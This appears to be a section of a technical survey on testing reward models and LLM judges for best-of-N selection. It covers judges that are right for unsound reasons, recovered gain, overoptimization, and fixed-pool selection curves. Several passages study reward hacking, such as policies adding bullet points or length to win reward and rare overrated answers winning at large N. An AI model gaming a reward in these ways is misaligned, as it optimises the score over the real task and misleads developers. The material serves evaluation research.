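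### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can also produce opposite training results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges that explain each verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's benchmark results kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

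Accuracy did not predict this. Lai and colleagues tested the judges on pairs from three benchmarks, and RRM-32B was slightly more accurate on two. They then checked how often a judge picked the better answer but missed the real reason in its explanation, for example by praising the answer's bullet points when it was better because it showed more empathy.

| Test | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
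|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts that had unsound reasons. Lai and colleagues use a fidelity score, which counts an item only if both the verdict and the explanation are right. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% and RRM-32B scores 30.6%, a gap of about 14 points, although their accuracies differ by less than one point. They argue that sound reasoning predicts training results better than accuracy alone.

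The explanation is plausible, because a judge that rewards bullet points will be right whenever the better answer happens to have them. A policy trained with that judge will soon add bullet points to everything, and its reward will keep rising. Score variance doesn't explain this case, since the reward rose in both runs and the problem was what the policy learned from it.

The two judges also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence by training judges from the same starting models, rewarding some for the verdict alone and requiring others to give a sound explanation too. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but unsound reasons fell from 44.6% in the first to 34.6% in the second. The judges trained to give sound reasons also produced better policies.

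The measure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasoning matched them. It also received the best fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, possibly because it favors explanations like its own. Lai and colleagues did check its decisions against human annotators. Since they split RewardBench 2 into pairs, their results don't show whether the usual four-candidate score would have distinguished the two judges. Scalar reward models give no explanations, so developers would have to look for the same faults by changing an answer's style and seeing whether its score changes.

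## From four candidates to many

A four-answer test has exactly one correct answer per item, whereas the 16 or 64 samples in best-of-N selection can include any number of correct answers. This changes both the chance level and the highest possible score. In best-of-N selection, picking a good answer is still useful even if a better one was available. The larger number of samples also gives rare, badly overrated answers many more chances to appear.

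### Random and perfect selectors

In real selection, unlike in a best-of-N test, the result of a random pick depends on the policy, not on N. If 40% of the policy's samples are correct, a random pick is correct 40% of the time, whether there are four samples or 64.

A perfect selector returns a correct answer whenever the samples include one. If a share q of the policy's samples for a prompt are correct, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the examples of 97% for ten samples at q = 30% and 99.5% for 50 samples at q = 10%.

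Those figures hold for a single prompt or a set of equally hard ones. On a real benchmark, q varies between prompts, and the policy may never solve some of them. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that follow written rules, some prompts have no correct candidate even at N = 16, so a perfect selector still scores below 100%.

The random and perfect selectors mark out the range in which a useful reward model can work. Recovered gain is the share of that range it covers:

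$$\text{recovered gain} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{perfect} - \text{random}}$$

It is 0 for random picks, 1 for perfect ones, and negative if the reward model does worse than picking at random.

Suppose the policy is right on 90% of its samples for two-fifths of the prompts, on 25% for another two-fifths, and never for the rest. Random picks are then correct 46% of the time. With 16 samples per prompt, a perfect selector finds a correct answer for practically all of the easy prompts and 99% of the harder ones in the second group, or 79.6% of the whole set. If a reward model's picks are correct on 66% of the prompts, it recovers 20 of the 33.6 points that a perfect selector gains over random picks, or about 60%.

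The perfect selector's score has to be calculated separately for each prompt. Putting the average q of 46% into the formula would give a score of almost 100%, and the same reward model would seem to recover only 37% of the gain.

A four-answer item with one correct answer only loosely imitates the middling prompts, where q = 25%. Four real samples from such a prompt contain exactly one correct answer 42% of the time, none 32% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. The bell-curve model with d = 1, which wins 76% of pairs, passes 55% of four-answer items. If it picked from four of this policy's samples instead, it would return a correct answer only 45% of the time, because nearly a third of those sets contain no correct answer.

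Four-answer items are less realistic imitations of prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy. If the policy is right nine times out of ten, the reward model mainly has to avoid an occasional bad answer, but if the policy is right once in 50 samples, the reward model has to find one correct answer among dozens of wrong ones.

### When the second-best answer is worth something

Essays and pieces of advice vary in quality by degree, so a pass-or-fail score misses much of what selection achieves. If the quality of four answers follows a normal curve, the best is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the policy's mean, the second 0.30 above, the third 0.30 below and the worst 1.03 below. In real selection, picking the second-best answer therefore still brings 29% of the possible improvement over the mean, while picking the worst gives a result well below it.

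One selector can find a best candidate more often than another and still have a lower average score. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, compares picking the candidate with the highest reward against always returning the agent's revised attempt. On one benchmark, picking by reward found a best candidate in 59% of cases, and the fixed rule did so in 66%. Yet the candidates picked by reward had a slightly higher average score, 91.5 against 91.0. The published figures imply that picking by reward recovered about 39% of the gain and the fixed rule 31%. The difference in average score is within the margin of error, so the result does not show that the reward was the better selector.

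### How much of the gain a noisy reward model gets

In Wen and colleagues' noise model (gold reward plus independent noise, both normal), pairwise accuracy also determines how much selection gains. Let r be the correlation between the score and the gold reward over the policy's answers to a prompt. With σ_g as the standard deviation of the gold reward and σ_z as that of the noise,

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

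The reward model orders two random answers to the same prompt correctly if the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their gold rewards. Both differences are normal with mean 0, and their correlation is also r. If v is the gold difference in standard units, the score difference in standard units is rv + √(1 − r²)·w, where w is independent noise.

The point (v, w) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two signs disagree only if it falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Their share of the full circle is arccos(r)/π, so pairwise accuracy is

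$$a = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Now let the reward model pick the highest-scoring of N answers, and measure everything from the policy's average. The expected maximum of N standard normal values, m_N, is 1.03 for four answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The winning score averages m_N times the standard deviation of the scores, which is σ_g/r. Only a share r² of a high score is real on average, because the rest is lucky noise. The expected gain in gold reward is therefore

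$$r^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_g}{r} \cdot m_N = r\,\sigma_g\,m_N$$

A perfect selector gains σ_g·m_N, so the fraction of that gain recovered is r at every N. Pairwise accuracy a gives r = sin(π(a − ½)).

Recovered gain divides the real gain by the gain a perfect selector would achieve, while the "real share of the gain" given earlier, r², divides it by the rise in the reward model's own score. At 75% accuracy, the real gain is 71% of the possible improvement and half of the apparent improvement.

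The last three columns show the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Recovered gain | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 67% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 71% | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

A reward model with 67% accuracy needs 100 samples to match one with 75% accuracy and 16 samples. At 60% accuracy, even 100 samples give a smaller gain than a perfect selector gets from three samples. A model with 60% accuracy still achieves nearly a third of the possible improvement.

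The conversion is valid only for random pairs of the policy's own answers, not for pairs that designers chose for being easy or hard. In the noise model, the reward model with 75% accuracy on random pairs orders 64% of pairs correctly when the answers differ by half a standard deviation, and 92% when they differ by two. Putting those two accuracies into the formula would give recovered gains of 42% and 97%, but the true figure is 71% in both cases.

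The conversion gives even stranger results on adversarial pairs. Starling-RM-7B's 31% on the adversarial part of Chat Hard would convert to −56%, as if its picks were far worse than random, though it chose correctly on 80% of the ordinary pairs in that section. To use the conversion, a developer should sample two answers per prompt from the policy and have people or a checker judge which is better.

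### Errors among the highest scores

In the noise model, more samples always help. With real reward models, overoptimization can make quality level off or fall as N grows.

Researchers usually plot overoptimization against a measure of how far selection has moved the output away from the original policy. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-N returns that answer N·u^(N−1) times as often as the policy would produce it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers. Since log u averages −1/N for the highest of N samples, the divergence is

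$$D_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Beirami and colleagues proved the formula is an upper limit more generally. The divergence is 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 6.16 at N = 1,280, so it grows less than tenfold while the number of samples grows 320-fold.

Selection can be unsafe even when the divergence is small. Best-of-N can return only answers that the policy produces, so the danger from a bad answer that the reward model overrates depends on how often the policy produces it. If it makes up one sample in a thousand, it will appear in a set of 16 samples 1.6% of the time and in a set of 1,280 samples 72% of the time. A test item with three rejected answers would contain it about 0.3% of the time.

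A hypothetical comparison shows how much this matters. Suppose a policy is right on 25% of its samples. One reward model makes small errors everywhere, and its scores follow the bell-curve model with d = 1. The second always scores correct answers above ordinary wrong ones, but 2% of the policy's samples are wrong answers that it scores above everything else. The pairs and four-answer items use random samples of correct and wrong answers.

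| Test or use | Small errors everywhere | Rare large errors | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 76% | 97% | 100% |
| Four-answer items | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| Selection from 4 samples | 45% | 64% | 68% |
| Selection from 16 samples | 64% | 72% | 99% |
| Selection from 64 samples | 77% | 27% | 100% |

The model with rare large errors does much better on both tests, and it also does better when selecting from 4 or 16 samples. With 64 samples it does worse, because an overrated answer is present 73% of the time and the model picks it whenever it appears. Its recovered gain falls from 90% at N = 4 to 63% at N = 16 and 3% at N = 64, whereas in the noise model it would stay constant. At N = 128 its picks are right 8% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

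Using four candidates instead of two does little to expose this fault. It lowers the model's score from 97% to 92%, which still looks excellent.

In Wen and colleagues' tests, quality eventually fell with one gold model but hardly fell with another, even for substitutes of similar accuracy. Rare large errors could explain this difference. However, the gold model that showed the fall was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, while the other was trained on unflipped labels. Some of the fall may therefore reflect quirks of the noisier gold model rather than worse answers.

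Long answers are one plausible source of overrated samples. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with one that builds its score from a few non-negative features. They report that the ordinary model was overoptimized in best-of-N selection as the divergence grew, while theirs stayed in line with the gold reward. On RM-Bench's hard items, the ordinary model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.49, and theirs at 0.12.

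The new model was also more accurate on ordinary pairs. For one of the two base models, accuracy on held-out preference data was 74.2%, against 68.8%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new model would select better than a Bradley-Terry model of equal accuracy. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the weaker preference for length.

### What a low pairwise error guarantees

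Pairwise accuracy can still support a guarantee about selection if the pairs come from the policy. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) define a reward model's error, ε, as how often it ranks two policy samples differently from the true reward, with ties counting as half. They judge selection by its win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a fresh sample from the policy.

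They then compare best-of-N with any better policy π* that a developer might want to match. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is at most

$$N\,\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon) \;+\; \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The first term covers reward hacking and grows with N. Best-of-N returns any answer at most N times as often as the original policy produces it, so selection can make the reward model's rare mistakes up to N times as common. The second term covers good answers that N samples are likely to miss. It is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the original policy's probability, and it shrinks as N grows.

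If we ignore the constant, the first term reaches 100% at about N = 22 when the error is 1%, and at N = 3 when the error is 25%. Beyond that point, the bound guarantees nothing. Under the noise model, a reward model with the same 25% error achieves 71% of the possible gain at every N. The bound is much more pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which all the errors are among the highest scores.

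Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing from the samples can do much better than best-of-N with a well-tuned N. To remove the harm from a large N, they propose returning a random answer from the top-scoring N/M samples, where M is now a fixed number that the developer sets. With 64 samples and M = 8, this method picks at random from the top eight.

In the invented example, this would raise the model with rare large errors from 27% to about 84%, because on average only 1.3 of the top eight answers would be overrated. It would lower the model with small errors from 77% to about 61%. The right choice depends on where a model's errors are, and developers can find that out only by looking at the highest-scoring answers.

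The theory also has a gap that matters for safety. A low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward, since a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one each count as one lost comparison.

### Hard prompts

More samples can be a particular problem when the policy rarely writes an acceptable answer. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trained a reward model on comparisons in which the simulated labeller could reject both answers. This gives the scores a zero point, above which an answer should be acceptable. They counted a false acceptance when the selected answer scored above zero but was unacceptable.

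Suppose that every sample for a prompt is unacceptable, and that each has a 5% chance of scoring above zero by mistake. The chance of a false acceptance is then 19% with four samples and 81% with 32. Even a perfect selector could not help. The system would have to decline to answer, which plain best-of-N never does.

In their experiment, a small language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. False acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. (Rho and Lee report using 1,000 prompts, but their precision of 88% would put those 210 among about 1,750 accepted answers, so the count doesn't convert into a reliable percentage.)

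The average true reward also rose over the same range, so the answers improved overall. A bad answer that scores below zero doesn't count as a false acceptance, and the highest of 32 scores is less likely to be below zero than a single score. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the winning score as a quality check without adjusting for N, but weaker evidence that selection itself made the answers worse.

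A robotics study shows a clearer decline. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested selection among candidate robot actions, with errors built into the verifier that scored them. Across all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect verifier raised it to 49.8%, so the flawed one achieved 53% of that gain. But in one group of safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The paper highlights that group for its strong effect, which isn't typical of the 60 cases.

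*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that accuracy levels off or falls beyond roughly 64 to 256 samples. This can only be a rule of thumb, because *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that accuracy fell with more samples on some datasets and rose steadily on others. Its early-stopping method improved accuracy only on the datasets where accuracy fell with more samples.

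### Testing on a fixed pool of samples

A test of selection should therefore use the policy's own samples and cover several values of N. The tester collects perhaps 64 answers to each prompt and determines the quality of each one. Every reward model then scores the same answers.

One pool gives results for every N up to its size, without any new sampling. Sort a prompt's M answers from the lowest score to the highest, and let g_k be the true quality of the answer in position k. If we draw N of the M answers at random, the answer in position k wins when the draw includes it and takes the other N − 1 from the k − 1 answers below it. The expected quality of the selected answer is

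$$Q_N = \sum_{k=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{k-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\, g_k$$

Plotting Q_N, averaged over the prompts, against N gives a selection curve. Random selection appears as a flat line, because its expected quality is the pool average at every N. Sorting the answers by true quality instead of by score gives the curve for perfect selection. These three curves give the recovered gain at each N.

The pool of answers for each prompt should be several times larger than the largest N of interest. With 64 answers and N = 16, the reward model selects the top-scoring answer in a quarter of the draws and other answers in the rest. With N = 64, it always selects the top-scoring answer, so the result depends on a single answer per prompt.

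If quality has no natural unit, testers can use ranks. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) measures a returned answer by its reward rank within the prompt's pool, scaled from 0 to 1. A selector that always takes the highest-ranked of N samples averages close to N/(N + 1), which is 0.80 for four samples and 0.94 for 16. To test a reward model this way, the ranks would have to come from true quality, not the model's own scores.

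Two studies come close to this design. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used 29 problems with 16 proofs each. It plots results for N = 1 to 16, with curves for the average proof and for the best proof by human scores. A judge that gave detailed marks stayed close to the best-proof curve, while judges that gave only a right-or-wrong verdict did much worse.

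*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) applied the idea to image generators, using 398 prompts and at least 32 images per prompt. It tested how many images a base model needs to match one image from a version trained with reinforcement learning. With a perfect selector, the base model needed between seven and eight images. With automatic selectors that someone could actually use, it still had not caught up at 32. Plotting only the perfect selector's results would have made sampling look much better than it is in practice.

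Bhatnagar also compared human and automatic judges of the selected images. People scored the base model's best-of-16 images 5.5 points below the trained model's single images. An automatic judge of the same type as the selector found no gap, because it accepted more of the selector's mistakes. An object-detection judge found a gap about twice as large as people did. A language model that supplies the quality labels in a pool should therefore differ from the reward models under test, and people should check some of the winning answers.

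Noisy labels also distort the perfect selector's curve. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) found this with robots, where the same action can succeed once and then fail. Choosing among 16 candidates by one observed outcome each seemed to improve success by 0.102, but the improvement was 0.009 when measured on outcomes not used for choosing, so most of the apparent gain was luck. A single human rating per answer could cause the same problem, so testers should use one set of ratings to find the best answer and another to measure its quality.

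Accuracy at each N is worth publishing because an average can hide a steep decline. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests selection at N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 but reports the average of the five accuracies. The invented model with rare large errors would fall from 77% at N = 8 to 8% at N = 128, yet its average would be 47%, the same as that of a model that scored 47% at every size.

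### Costs and ageing

Sampling 64 answers to each of 300 prompts produces 19,200 answers, compared with 1,200 for a four-answer test on the same prompts. Most developers can afford to generate and score that many, and programs can check mathematics and code cheaply. Wen and colleagues used N = 1,280 for 2,733 prompts and ten reward models, which they count as about 35 million samplings and scorings.

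Human judgment takes far more work. In the study of mathematical proofs, three experts scored 464 proofs to cover only 29 problems. A large pool of answers doesn't make up for so few prompts, because another 29 problems could give quite different curves. Even with 300 prompts and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 6 points. Testers who depend on experts might do better to use 16 answers per prompt and more prompts, though they would miss errors that appear only at larger N.

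The pool also becomes outdated as the policy changes. If training raises q from 25% to 60% on a group of prompts, the gap between random and perfect selection at N = 16 shrinks from 74 points to 40, and the policy stops producing some of its old wrong answers. It may also make new mistakes, including ones that the reward model overrates. A pool from the starting policy therefore tests the reward model only for the beginning of reinforcement learning.

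Developers can keep the prompts and the checking procedure and sample new answers from later versions of the policy. This takes little work for automatically checked tasks but a lot for the rest. Reward models can still be compared fairly on an old pool, because each scores the same answers, but the curves describe selection only for the policy that generated those answers.
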